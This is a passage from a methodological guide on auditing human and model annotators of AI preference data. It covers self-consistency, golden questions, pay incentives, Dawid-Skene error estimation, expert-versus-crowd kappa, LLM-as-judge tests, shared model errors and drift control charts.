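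The researchers selected the 44 cases for differing by at least 15 points, so the cases show that large reversals happen, but not how often. Kirk and colleagues had earlier examined a different set of 44 cases, not selected for disagreement, in which the same participant rated identical responses to the same prompt. The median difference was 1 point and the mean was 5.8, compared with a mean range of 35 points when different people rated the same response. But most of those duplicates probably appeared side by side, which makes it easy to match the scores. Some of the newer 44 may also have appeared side by side, since PRISM showed two responses from the same model after the first turn.

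The classification depends heavily on the researchers' judgment. They assigned a case to "no real preference" largely because they could not imagine a stable preference about that kind of content. All 18 cases involving greetings and similar exchanges were put in this category, but this is weak support for the categories because the researchers' method made that result likely. The researchers acknowledge that others might classify borderline cases differently.

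It is also uncertain how far these results apply to comparisons. Suppose an annotator scores two responses 80 and 60 on Monday, and 60 and 40 on Friday. Both scores fall by 20 points and so count as inconsistent, but the annotator prefers the same response on both days.

### Does removing inconsistent annotators change the result?

The paper's headline finding is that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. The researchers simulated panels of five annotators and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. According to the appendix, removing the less consistent half of annotators changed the label of 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and removing the more consistent half changed 11. These add up to 28, or 18.7%, so the headline figure appears to combine the results of two opposite filters.

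Even that figure has little to do with repeated judgments. The researchers sorted annotators by comparing how much each person's scores varied among prompts on one theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied in random sets of that person's scores. But prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, so someone who gives a mild privacy question 20 and a severe one 80 will look less consistent than someone who gives both 100.

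This may also explain why the "consistent" annotators rated prompts 13 points higher on average. The researchers interpret that gap as evidence that inconsistency makes harm labels too lenient, but the gap could equally arise because some annotators distinguish mild from severe prompts while others rate nearly everything as severe. Flipped labels are also especially likely in PluriHarms because Li and colleagues chose borderline prompts, aiming for 64% to fall between 0.4 and 0.6 on a harm scale from 0 to 1.

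Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone doesn't explain the inconsistencies, because they persist among annotators who pass attention checks and vary with wording and content. They also found no clear divide between good and bad annotators, and age, education, politics and other traits hardly predicted who was inconsistent. This is evidence against blaming a few careless people, but not against occasional lapses of attention that affect everyone.

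A second objection is that statistical models can already account for each annotator's errors. The researchers acknowledge these models but argue that a person with no opinion and a person swayed by wording call for different remedies. They would discard the first person's label and ask the second person a better question. This is a good argument for finding out why labels are unstable, though their classification is only a rough way to do so.

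They calculate that repeating 5% of the labels in a 10,000-label project at $0.50 per label would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. At that price, their case for hidden repeats is strong, even if the published inconsistency rates are too high. They leave open whether filtering or weighting labels by consistency would improve a reward model.

### Known-answer questions and pay

Unlike repeated questions, known-answer questions test annotators against an outside standard. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that these questions need answers that are certain and should look like the rest of the work. If people legitimately disagree about the answer, a wrong response is not evidence of carelessness. If a known-answer question is easy to recognize, annotators can answer it carefully and neglect the rest.

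To find suitable questions, they had a reward model score unlabeled comparisons and kept those on which it was most confident. For most of the six datasets they tried, the model's choices matched the human labels on more than 90% of the tenth of comparisons where it was most confident. They suggest that human experts then check the selection. If one answer in ten is wrong and nobody corrects it, a careful annotator will fail one question in ten. The method also favors comparisons that are easy for an existing model, so the questions cannot test whether annotators notice what the model misses.

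The researchers tested their questions on 90 annotators recruited through the platform Prolific. Some received realistic known-answer questions chosen this way, and others received explicit instructions such as "Please select the first option". In both groups, annotators who passed every check were more accurate on the other comparisons than those who missed one. The gap was larger for the realistic questions, so they were better for identifying careful annotators.

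Requiring a perfect score is too strict. Someone who answers 97% of test questions correctly has a 26% chance of missing at least one out of ten. If the passing score were eight out of ten, that person would pass 99.7% of the time, and a random guesser would pass 5.5% of the time. The developer also needs a large supply of questions, since annotators can learn to recognize a small set. Liu and colleagues recommend a few tens of questions, up to about a hundred.

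One paper quotes a Reddit user who claimed to have earned almost $2,000 on the annotation platform Outlier. The user wrote that people "tried to cheat and scam the system" and then complained about losing their pay. But a hidden test can be unfair to honest workers, who cannot dispute an answer key they never see. Telling annotators the pass mark and letting them contest failed questions would reduce that risk without revealing the questions in advance.

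Developers can also tie pay to the results. In the simplest scheme, annotators receive a base wage and a bonus if their score passes a threshold. Ordinary statistics suggests that with enough questions the test should become almost error-free very quickly. Liu and colleagues prove that this fails when annotators respond to the incentive, because a more precise test lets them reduce their effort until they only just pass. With n test questions, the employer's loss from being unable to observe effort directly shrinks only in proportion to

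1 / √(n log n)

*How Humans Help LLMs* shows that the loss shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/n, if pay rises steadily with the score. Going from 25 to 100 questions would then cut the loss to a quarter, compared with about two fifths under the threshold bonus. These results don't show how large the loss is in a real project, and they assume that the score measures what the employer wants. Paying for self-agreement rewards annotators who write down their earlier answers, and paying for agreement with colleagues rewards those who guess what the colleagues will choose.

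### Response times

If the software already keeps timestamps, measuring response times requires no extra data collection. At a typical reading speed of about 240 words a minute, two 300-word responses take two and a half minutes to read, so an annotator who regularly decides in 20 seconds is not reading both in full.

A single fast answer is weak evidence of carelessness, since one of the responses may be obviously wrong from its first sentence. The auditor should look for annotators who are fast on nearly everything, after allowing for text length, and check whether their fast answers are less consistent on hidden repeats. Slow answers don't prove care, because the annotator may have left the screen open. If the project sets a time limit or pays by the task, short times may reflect the employer's pressure more than the annotator's attitude. The auditor should examine any change in pay or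 deadlines before blaming individuals if the whole team speeds up after it.

### Estimating error rates without an answer key

An auditor can also estimate each annotator's error rate from patterns of disagreement. The standard method, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, alternates between estimating the right answers and estimating how often each annotator gives them.

Suppose annotators P, Q and R all label the same 100 comparisons, with the responses in random order.

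| Pattern | Comparisons |
| --- | --- |
| All three agree | 51 |
| P disagrees with the other two | 11 |
| Q disagrees with the other two | 15 |
| R disagrees with the other two | 23 |

1. The auditor starts by treating the majority vote as correct. P then appears to be right on 89% of comparisons, Q on 85% and R on 77%.

2. The auditor uses these accuracies to weigh the votes. When P disagrees with Q and R, the odds that Q and R are right are (0.85/0.15) × (0.77/0.23) ÷ (0.89/0.11) = 2.3, which is a probability of 70%. When R disagrees with P and Q, the probability that P and Q are right is 93%.

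3. The auditor recalculates the accuracies, giving partial credit for uncertain answers. For each of the 11 comparisons on which P stood alone, P now gets 0.30 of a correct answer instead of zero. The new accuracies are 88%, 82% and 72%.

4. The auditor repeats steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing. They settle at 90%, 80% and 70%, so the estimated error rates are 10%, 20% and 30%.

At the end, when P disagrees with both Q and R, the two sides are almost equally likely to be right, so P's vote counts for about as much as Q's and R's combined.

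With three annotators there is a shortcut that checks the result. P and Q agree on 74% of comparisons, P and R on 66%, and Q and R on 62%. Doubling each rate and subtracting one gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, and P's accuracy is

[1 + √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24)] / 2 = 0.90

The example uses one error rate per annotator, but the full method estimates a separate rate for each true label. This matters for harm labels because an annotator may miss many harmful responses but rarely flag a safe one as harmful.

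The method assumes that each comparison has a correct answer and that annotators make mistakes independently. It therefore treats a shared mistake, like the one in the sky comparison, as the correct answer. A physicist who joined that team would appear to be the only one making mistakes.

### A consistent minority

Differences in taste cause a similar problem. Suppose ten annotators agree on every comparison except those between a short response and a detailed one, which make up 40% of the dataset. Seven of them prefer short responses and three prefer detailed ones. One of the seven is careless and guesses on a random 40% of all comparisons each time.

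| Annotator | Matches the majority vote | Self-agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Careful, prefers short responses | 100% | 100% |
| Careless, prefers short responses | 80% | 68% |
| Careful, prefers detailed responses | 60% | 100% |

Removing the annotators who agree least with the majority will remove the three careful people who like detail and keep the one who guesses. Dawid and Skene's method would make a similar mistake, because it would count the minority's preference as errors, at a rate of about 40%. The remaining labels would agree with each other more often, and a reward model trained on them would learn that short responses are nearly always better.

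Hidden repeats distinguish annotators who hold a minority view from careless ones, since only the former give stable answers. An auditor who finds someone with low agreement with others but high self-agreement should look at which comparisons they dispute. If these have something in common, such as length, the annotator probably has a different standard. That standard might be a legitimate taste or a misreading of the instructions, so the next step is to ask the annotator about it.

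### Annotators who use AI

All of these tests become less informative if annotators get their answers from a chatbot. Cox's *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026), published by 404 Media, reports that several of the thousands of contractors OpenAI relies on to improve its models lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026) describes the work as evaluation tasks and adds that internal rules prohibit ChatGPT, the writing assistant Grammarly, and AI detectors. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026), the agencies involved manage more than 10,000 contractors and audit them for AI use. The dismissals show that some contractors use AI for this work, but not how many.

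Shared AI use can raise agreement while removing the human judgment that the developer is paying for. Suppose annotators agree with each other 73% of the time and with a certain chatbot 70% of the time. If each of them secretly gives a random half of their comparisons to that chatbot, and it always gives the same answer to the same comparison, their agreement rate becomes

0.25 × 100% + 0.5 × 70% + 0.25 × 73% = 78%

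If the annotators use it for everything, they agree 100% of the time. An auditor who looked only at agreement would conclude that they had improved.

Tests of individual annotators may not reveal that someone is submitting a chatbot's answers. A chatbot will often give the same answer when an item is secretly repeated, and it will often get known-answer questions right, especially if a similar model helped to choose them. The annotator can wait before submitting so that the response time looks normal. Swapping the order in which the two responses are displayed may expose the chatbot if it favors one position.

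AI detectors analyze writing, so they can't tell whether an annotator used a chatbot to choose between A and B. If annotators also write explanations, the auditor can look for the same phrasing from people who have never worked together. The auditor can also check whether someone agrees with one chatbot much more often than other annotators do, especially on comparisons where that chatbot is known to be wrong. High agreement on ordinary comparisons is weaker evidence, because the person may share the chatbot's preferences.

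## Comparing annotators with experts and with language models

Consistency tests cannot catch an annotator who is consistently wrong, such as one who believes the sky gets its color from the sea. To find out whether a pool of crowd workers judges well, an auditor needs experts to label some of the same comparisons.

### Experts first, then the crowd

The auditor draws a random sample of the comparisons that the crowd pool has labeled and gives each one to at least two experts. The experts work independently, using the same screen and guidelines as the crowd. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, suggest linguists, medical experts, specially trained crowd workers or the researchers themselves as the trusted group. Nobody should have reason to doubt the group's qualifications or its understanding of the guidelines. In OpenAI's 2020 summarization project, the researchers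 served as the trusted group.

An audit needs a second expert because experts also disagree with each other. Suppose crowd annotators match one expert on 70% of comparisons, and a second expert matches the first on only 73%. The crowd then agrees with the first expert almost as often as the second expert does. With only one expert, the auditor could mistake the crowd's 30% disagreement for its error rate. The auditor should therefore measure agreement between experts before evaluating the crowd.

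The next step is to compare agreement within each pool. If crowd annotators agree with each other much more than the experts do, Wong and colleagues suspect collusion, or guidelines so simple that they no longer capture what the researchers care about. If crowd annotators agree much less, the reason may be vague guidelines, unequal skill or just a more varied group of people. Similar agreement in the two pools doesn't prove that they share a standard, because each could be consistent about different things.

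### Separating noise from a different standard

To compare the pools directly, the auditor pairs every crowd label on a comparison with every expert label on it. Two crowd labels and two expert labels make four pairs. Cross-pool kappa is then

κ_cross = 1 − (disagreement among these pairs) / (disagreement expected by chance)

where the chance term comes from pairing crowd and expert labels across the whole sample without regard to which comparison they belong to. For forced choices in random order, this is again 2p − 1, so 70% agreement between the pools gives 0.40.

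A low cross-pool kappa can mean that the pools have different standards, or only that one of them is noisy. Wong and colleagues address this by dividing by the agreement within the pools:

normalized κ_cross = κ_cross / √(κ_crowd × κ_expert)

If kappa is 0.44 within the crowd pool, 0.46 within the expert pool, and 0.40 between the pools, dividing the cross-pool kappa by the geometric mean of the other two gives 0.40 / √(0.44 × 0.46) = 0.89. Crowd annotators and experts then agree with each other nearly as well as either group agrees internally. A cross-pool kappa of 0.20 would give 0.44, which suggests that the pools often favor different responses.

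For forced choices in random order, the normalized figure is the correlation, across comparisons, between the share of the crowd pool that would choose A and the share of the expert pool that would.

Wong and colleagues tested the method on four million judgments of facial expressions in videos, collected in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur. For "awe", the cross-pool kappa between Mexico City and Budapest was only 0.08. But kappa within each city was just 0.12, which gives a normalized figure of 0.69, so much of the disagreement was noise. For "contentment", by contrast, kappa was 0.45 within Mexico City and 0.64 within Kuala Lumpur but −0.03 between them, so annotators in each city were fairly consistent with one another, but their judgments were unrelated to those in the other city.

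Normalization removes the effect of noise, so it can hide carelessness. If crowd annotators share the experts' standard but guess on half of all comparisons, the normalized figure is still a perfect 1.00. Dividing by the experts' kappa alone, which Wong and colleagues mention as an alternative for comparisons with experts, gives 0.50, which reflects the guessing.

| Situation | κ within crowd | κ within experts | κ between pools | Normalized | Divided by experts' κ |
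| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similar standards | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Different standards | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Same standard, but the crowd guesses half the time | 0.115 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

An audit should report all three kappas and both ratios. Each ratio also needs a confidence interval, again computed by resampling both comparisons and annotators. When agreement within a pool is close to zero, the normalized figure becomes unstable and can exceed 1.

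Older comparisons often don't report agreement rates within each group of annotators. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou et al., 2024) describes a test at the Chinese developer Baichuan, in which highly educated, specially trained internal annotators and external annotators from the general public judged the same 209 comparisons. The two groups gave the same verdict (first better, second better or equal) on 70% and opposite verdicts on 4.5%, or about nine comparisons. In most disagreements, therefore, one group preferred a response and the other rated the two equal. Without agreement rates within each group, we cannot tell whether training had given the internal annotators a different standard.

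### Experts and crowd annotators in MultiPref

MultiPref is better suited to this kind of audit. Each comparison has four labels, two from ordinary crowd annotators and two from screened experts. Its creators assumed that annotators within a group do not vary. Jha tested that assumption in *Whose Gold?* and found that the two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of comparisons, counting a tie as a third label.

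Each pool had only two annotators, so a disagreement left no majority. Jha therefore based the main analysis on the 2,885 comparisons where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd annotators agreed with each other. On these, the two pools gave different labels 23.6% of the time and named opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Results were similar on a second dataset, MT-Bench. In the 246 cases where each group was unanimous, the benchmark's authors and its recruited experts gave different labels 30.5% of the time and named opposite winners 8.5% of the time.

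Including the other MultiPref comparisons requires a rule for split pairs, and the results depend heavily on it.

| Rule when two annotators in a pool differ | Pools give different labels | Opposite winners | Models that change rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the comparison out | 23.6% | 9.2% | 0 of 6 |
| Call it a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% | 0 of 6 |
| Prefer A, then B, then tie | 44.9% | 29.8% | 0 of 6 |
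| Prefer B, then tie, then A | 36.6% | 9.4% | 0 of 6 |
| Prefer A, then tie, then B | 49.8% | 16.8% | 4 of 6 |

The highest rate of opposite winners, 29.8%, is largely an artifact of the third rule, which makes A the experts' winner when one expert chose A and the other chose B. If both crowd annotators chose B, that split counts as a reversal. The last rule changes the ranking because it favors A in a dataset where annotators chose B 1.78 times as often as A.

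Jha argues that 9.2% is a floor because unanimous comparisons are easier than the rest. But the 2.5% in the second row is the same 265 or so reversals divided by all 10,461 comparisons instead of 2,885. Which figure is more useful depends on whether a developer would train on the split comparisons.

A larger problem is that the 9.2% has no baseline, since two pairs of annotators from a single pool would also sometimes name opposite winners. Suppose experts and crowd annotators were interchangeable, and on every comparison each person had a two-thirds chance of picking the more popular response, a one-sixth chance of picking the other and a one-sixth chance of calling a tie. Any two people would disagree 50% of the time, as the experts did. Both pairs would be unanimous on 25% of comparisons, and within that 25% they would give different labels 20% of the time and name opposite winners 9.9%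 of the time. If everyone instead agreed on a quarter of comparisons and chose among the three labels at random on the rest, pairs that were both unanimous would name opposite winners 5.6% of the time. Most of the 9.2% could therefore be ordinary disagreement unrelated to expertise. The normalized cross-pool kappa would help to settle this, and MultiPref has the labels needed to calculate it.

The models' win rates are better evidence of a real difference between the two pools. Switching from expert to crowd labels changed them by −2.1 to +2.8 points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. If each of the six models appears in about 3,500 comparisons, random disagreement alone would produce a standard deviation of roughly one point. The pools therefore seem to favor somewhat different models, unless the habits of a few prolific annotators explain the extra variation.

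### Would a different pool change the rankings?

Both pools ranked the six models in the same order. Jha argues that this is weak reassurance, because the result depends on how far apart the models are. Two adjacent models swap places if switching pools raises the lower one relative to the higher one by more than the gap between them. Since these relative shifts have a standard deviation of 2.6 points, a pair separated by 0.8 points has a 38% chance of swapping.

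Jha extrapolates by spreading more models evenly over the same range of win rates. Ten models would be 2.2 points apart, and each neighboring pair would have about a one in five chance of swapping. The chance that at least one of the nine pairs swaps is 86%, and with 20 models the chance of at least one swap is above 99.9%.

This calculation assumes that the shifts are normally distributed and independent across models, and that a standard deviation estimated from six models applies to others. Jha supports it by noting that the formula gives 28% for six models, the same as a bootstrap of the real data. That match appears to be a coincidence, because the formula's 28% is for six evenly spaced models. The real models are unevenly spaced, and one pair alone had a 38% chance of swapping. Applied to the real gaps, the formula gives roughly 60%. The bootstrap also measures something different,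 because it resamples comparisons but keeps the labels these annotators gave.

The 86% is therefore a rough guess, though the reasoning behind it is sound. The closer the models' scores are, the more easily a change of annotators will reorder them. A swap between two nearly equal models may also matter little. But a reward model learns from individual labels, so a stable ranking is no evidence that a different pool of annotators would give the same labels.

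### When experts disagree on principle

These comparisons treat the expert pool as a standard, which works poorly if the experts themselves want different things. The psychiatrists in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) are the clearest example.

Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 responses to invented mental health prompts, without knowing which of four language models had written each one. They scored eight qualities on five-point scales with detailed descriptions. Before starting, they spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales and discussing practice ratings. The researchers calculated Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variation in single ratings that reflects differences between the responses.

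| Quality | ICC | Alpha |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 |
| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 0.131 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 |

The researchers classed an ICC below 0.40 as poor. Averaging all three psychiatrists' ratings raised the ICC only to between 0.223 and 0.556. Ratings deviated by an average of 0.60 points on responses about suicide, compared with 0.46 points on responses about attention-deficit disorder. According to the abstract, suicide and self-harm produced the most disagreement of any category, but the paper's table shows slightly more for responses about hallucinations.

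In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different priorities. Psychiatrist A looked first for anything that could hurt someone. Psychiatrist B worried that a safe response might be "so cold or generic that the person closes the chat". Psychiatrist C stressed cultural context and gave high marks for boundaries only if the response explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI. Few did, and C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. A was satisfied if a response did not pose as therapy and suggested professional help. Of the 170 responses that A gave a 4 for boundaries, C gave 163 a 2.

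This is good evidence that the low figure for boundaries came from a difference of principle, since C's rule was explicit and C applied it consistently. The evidence is weaker for the other qualities. The interviews came after the ratings, so the psychiatrists may have been rationalizing, and with only one psychiatrist for each outlook, we can't separate the school of thought from the individual's habits. The researchers also argue that C was consistently strict because C gave the highest scores for potential harm. But they say in one place that 5 is the best score on every quality and in another that high scores mean more harm. If 5 was the best score, C considered the responses less harmful than the other two psychiatrists did, which would undercut the argument.

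A difference in strictness alone could produce the negative alpha, although the researchers take it to show that when one psychiatrist scored high, others systematically scored low. If one person rates every response 4 and another rates every response 2, alpha is about −1, even though neither has ranked any response above another.

Strictness cancels out when people compare two responses, so the psychiatrists would probably have disagreed less about comparisons than these coefficients suggest. But A and B might well choose differently between a cautious, cold response and a warm, slightly risky one.

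Psychiatrists also show low agreement in work unrelated to AI. The study cites field trials of psychiatry's diagnostic manual in which kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78, depending on the diagnosis. When experts have different principles, the auditor should compare the crowd pool with each expert separately, because a single cross-pool kappa would measure the crowd against an average standard that no expert holds.

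### Can a language model be the second annotator?

Experts are expensive, so developers often want a language model to supply the second label. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a way to decide whether that is justified. They check whether the model matches a group of annotators about as well as a member of that group does.

1. At least three annotators label the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen comparisons, and the model labels them too.

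2. The auditor sets one annotator, P, aside. On each comparison, the auditor counts how many of the remaining annotators match the model and how many match P.

3. The model scores a point if it matches at least as many as P does. P scores a point if P matches at least as many as the model does. If they match equally many, both score.

4. A one-sided paired t-test checks whether the model's share of points is higher than P's share minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects the cost of human labels. Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 for crowd annotators, 0.15 for skilled ones and 0.2 for experts.

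5. The auditor repeats steps 2 to 4 with each of the other annotators set aside, and corrects the results for having run several tests.

6. The model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

Suppose that on 100 comparisons the model agrees with more of the other annotators than P does on 12, P agrees with more on 18, and they tie on 70. Ties count for both, so the model's share of points is 0.82 and P's is 0.88. With an allowance of 0.2, the test statistic is (0.06 − 0.2) / 0.055 = −2.6, which is significant, so the model "beats" P despite doing slightly worse. With an allowance of 0.1, the statistic is −0.7 and the model does not beat P. The allowance is larger for experts because they cost more, so the test allows a larger shortfall where the human labels are likely to be best. An audit should report the result for several allowances.

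Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. With the right prompting, at least one model passed on nine of them. The exception was MT-Bench, the only dataset of pairwise comparisons. In the main experiment on MT-Bench, no model beat any of the three experts, who agreed with each other 66% of the time. The models tested, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, are now several generations old.

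*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer test and reports results for more recent models. The test is designed for datasets in which different people label different comparisons. The auditor draws a random sample of comparisons with replacement, takes three human labels for each, and calculates alpha. The auditor then replaces one human label per comparison with the model's and recalculates alpha. The model passes if, in at least 95% of such samples, alpha falls by less than a tenth of the human disagreement (one minus the human alpha).

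Under the default prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations (35%). On MultiPref, human alpha was 0.28, and including a label from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.33. Two of the three pairs in a mixed panel involve the model, so its agreement with a typical annotator must be about 0.36, higher than the annotators' agreement with each other. A model can reach this higher agreement by reliably picking the more popular response, whether or not that response is better.

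The margin grows as human agreement falls, so the test is most lenient where the labels are noisiest. A model that answers at random leaves only one of the three pairs in each panel intact, which cuts alpha by two thirds. If human alpha is 0.20, it falls by 0.13, which exceeds the margin of 0.08. If human alpha is 0.10, it falls by 0.07, which is within the margin of 0.09, so random answers can pass. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only where human alpha is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences about AI-generated images, video and speech fell below that threshold.

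Whether a model passes also depends on whose labels make up the human panel. On DICES, a dataset of conversations that annotators rated for safety, four models passed when the researchers drew panels from all annotators. Only one of the four, Gemma 3 12B, also passed in each of 13 demographic groups. An auditor who cares about expert judgment should likewise run the test on expert labels alone, because a model can pass on a mixed pool by agreeing with the non-experts.

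### Which pool do models follow?

Jha had three open-weight models judge 2,500 MultiPref comparisons each. All three matched the crowd pool's majority more often than the experts'.

| Model | Matches experts | Matches crowd | Difference | Changes its choice when the order is swapped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 points | 44.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 points | 24.5% |
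| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 points | 23.7% |

The agreement figures cover only comparisons where the model gave the same answer in both display orders. In the analysis Jha had committed to in advance, which covers all comparisons, the differences shrink to 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, and two of the three are no longer clearly different from zero. The lean toward the crowd is probably real but small.

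The cause of the models' lean toward crowd annotators is uncertain. Crowd annotators may have supplied much of the preference data on which these models trained, or the crowd's labels may be less noisy and so easier for any model to match. Jha rejected the second explanation because it predicts a stronger lean in models that are less sensitive to order, and the lean was weaker in those models. However, the comparison covers three models whose margins of error overlap, so it is weak evidence either way. The Baichuan test found a lean in the other direction, with GPT-4 matching the trained annotators on 64% of 85 comparisons and the external ones on 44%. Yan and colleagues chose those comparisons mainly because the two groups had disagreed, so the 64% is not comparable with the groups' 70% agreement with each other, although the paper presents the two figures side by side.

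Display order had a much larger effect than the choice of pool, as the last column shows, and so did the format of the answer. When Jha kept the prompt and model fixed but asked for a bare digit instead of a short structured record, the model gave the same label on only 47.2% of 500 comparisons. Of the labels that changed, 146 moved from A to B and 3 from B to A. An auditor who uses a model as an annotator should therefore show it each comparison in both orders, fix the output format before starting, and record the orders and format used. The effect of changing the format halfway through a project could be mistaken for a sudden change in the human annotators' accuracy.

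Models also disagree with each other about what counts as safe. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, asked six models whether responses to about 350 prompts were safe. On English prompts about violence and similar dangers, alpha between the models was 0.60. On prompts asking for automated decisions or for advice in regulated fields such as finance, alpha was −0.04, even though pairs of models gave the same answer 74% of the time.

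Much of this comes from one strict model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which called most of the regulated advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give it. If Haiku had objected to 79% of the responses and the other five models to none, pairs of models would agree 74% of the time and alpha would be −0.15. As in the psychiatrists' dispute over boundaries, one annotator held a rule that the others did not share. The study had no human labels, so it cannot show which standard people would prefer.

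### Errors that models share

Language models can agree on a label and still be wrong, because they can share errors. Comparing two models reveals errors specific to one of them, but misses errors that every model makes, since those affect both models' labels in the same way. In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, Gun (2026) measured how much error this can hide.

Four open-weight models read the same passages from 15,600 annual reports by American companies and flagged reports that stated a numerical debt covenant, such as a maximum ratio of debt to earnings. They followed the same prompt and rules. Gun then changed one rule for all four models to count loan agreements attached to a report as well as its main text. The share of reports that each model flagged rose by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points. Disagreement between pairs of models changed by at most 0.3 points, so someone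 checking only the agreement rate would not have noticed how much the old rule missed.

To find the remaining errors, Gun had two stronger models from other developers read 420 reports in full. These models confirmed a covenant in 138 of 140 reports that all four original models had flagged, and found one in 16 of 220 reports where the original four had found none. After weighting the results and including 50 more misses from a separate check, Gun found that about 5% of the unanimous negatives were wrong. All four original models had missed the covenant in an estimated one in eight of the reports that contained one.

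All 16 misses had causes other than simple oversight. In five, the covenant was outside the passages the models received. Eight involved a kind of clause the prompt had not asked for, and two had limits stated as formulas, which the rules did not count. In the last case, all four models found the covenant, but a checking rule rejected their quotations because the sentence ran across a page break.

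These figures depend on Gun's broad definition of a covenant. Under a narrower definition, only about 1% of the unanimous negatives were wrong. The readers were also language models, so their agreement on 410 of the 420 reports is open to the same objection. As a partial check, Gun labeled 30 clauses without seeing the readers' answers. Gun's labels matched theirs on 24 clauses and differed on two, and Gun left the other four undecided.

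Using more varied models helps less than one might hope. Gun asked twelve models from nine developers a related question about 500 documents and compared their answers with those of a stronger model. Both models in a pair typically disagreed with the stronger model 5.5 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Some of that overlap could come from hard documents or from mistakes by the stronger model.

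Statistical models of annotator error do not solve the problem either. Gun applied Dawid and Skene's method to the four models' answers and estimated that the chance of a unanimous negative being wrong was below 1 in 10,000. Reading the reports showed that 5% of the unanimous negatives were wrong.

Extracting facts from company reports differs from judging preferences, but errors cancel out in the same way. If several models are prompted to prefer the more complete response, and all treat the longer one as more complete, they will agree on many bad labels. Developers who use reward models to clean preference data run a similar risk.

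A common workflow is to accept labels when models agree and send only the remaining comparisons to people. An auditor should also send experts a random sample of the comparisons on which the models agreed. If experts find no errors in 60 of these, the true error rate could still be as high as 5%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 comparisons with no errors. The experts should see the full prompt and both responses, but should not work from the instructions given to the models, or they may repeat the models' mistakes.

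## Tracking annotators over time

Agreement between annotators can stay the same even when their shared preference reverses. Suppose every comparison pairs a concise response with a padded one, and each annotator independently picks the concise response 70% of the time. Two annotators then agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of comparisons. If six months later the whole team has come to prefer padding, and each annotator picks the concise response only 30% of the time, two annotators still agree on 58%. But a reward model trained on the new labels would learn to favor padded responses instead of concise ones.

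Agreement can also fall while the average choice stays the same. Suppose annotators all prefer the concise response in the same 70% of comparisons. If each annotator later prefers it in a random 70%, agreement drops from 100% to 58%. An audit therefore has to track both the agreement rate and the choices. To track the choices, the auditor needs to include tracking comparisons in every batch, as OpenAI's 2020 summarization team did in most of its batches. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists drift among the common sources of error in preference data and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits.

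### A control chart for choices

The auditor can repeat the same comparisons in every batch, or use fresh comparisons of a fixed type, such as responses from one frozen model against responses from another. Either way, the number to record is the choice rate, for instance the share of tracking comparisons on which annotators pick the newer model's response. A control chart plots this rate for each batch between two limits:

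limits = p ± 3 × √[p(1 − p) / n]

where p is the baseline choice rate and n is the number of tracking comparisons per batch. With a baseline of 70% and 200 comparisons, the standard error is 3.24 points and the limits are 60.3% and 79.7%. If nothing changes, a batch will fall outside them by chance about once in 370 batches.

The chart detects large, sudden shifts well. If the true rate drops to 60%, about half of all batches will fall below the lower limit. If it drops to 65%, only about 8% will, so the auditor will wait 12 batches on average for an alarm.

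These limits assume that the labels are independent and that the auditor knows the baseline precisely. If a few people supply all 200 labels, the limits are too narrow. A design effect of 2 would widen them to about 56% and 84%. A baseline from a single batch is too uncertain, so it is better to average the first ten or so batches and check that they vary about as much as the formula predicts. If they vary more, the auditor should base the limits on the observed variation.

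Opposite changes in annotators' choice rates can cancel out in the team's average. If half of a large team moves from 70% to 90% and the other half moves from 70% to 50%, the team's choice rate stays at 70%. If the annotators choose independently, their average agreement also stays the same, at 58%. The auditor can see the split only in individual choice rates. When an annotator labels 20 tracking comparisons per batch, their choice rate for one batch has a standard error of about 10 points, so the auditor should pool many batches before judging one person.

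### Slow changes

A control chart treats each batch separately, so it can miss a decline of a point or so per batch for a long time. A cumulative-sum chart adds up small shortfalls from batch to batch:

new sum = max(0, old sum + baseline − allowance − choice rate)

The allowance is usually half the smallest change that matters. To detect a five-point fall from 70%, the auditor sets it at 2.5 points, so a batch adds to the sum only if its rate is below 67.5%. In this example, the alarm sounds when the sum passes 11 points.

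| Batch | Choice rate | 67.5 minus choice rate | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
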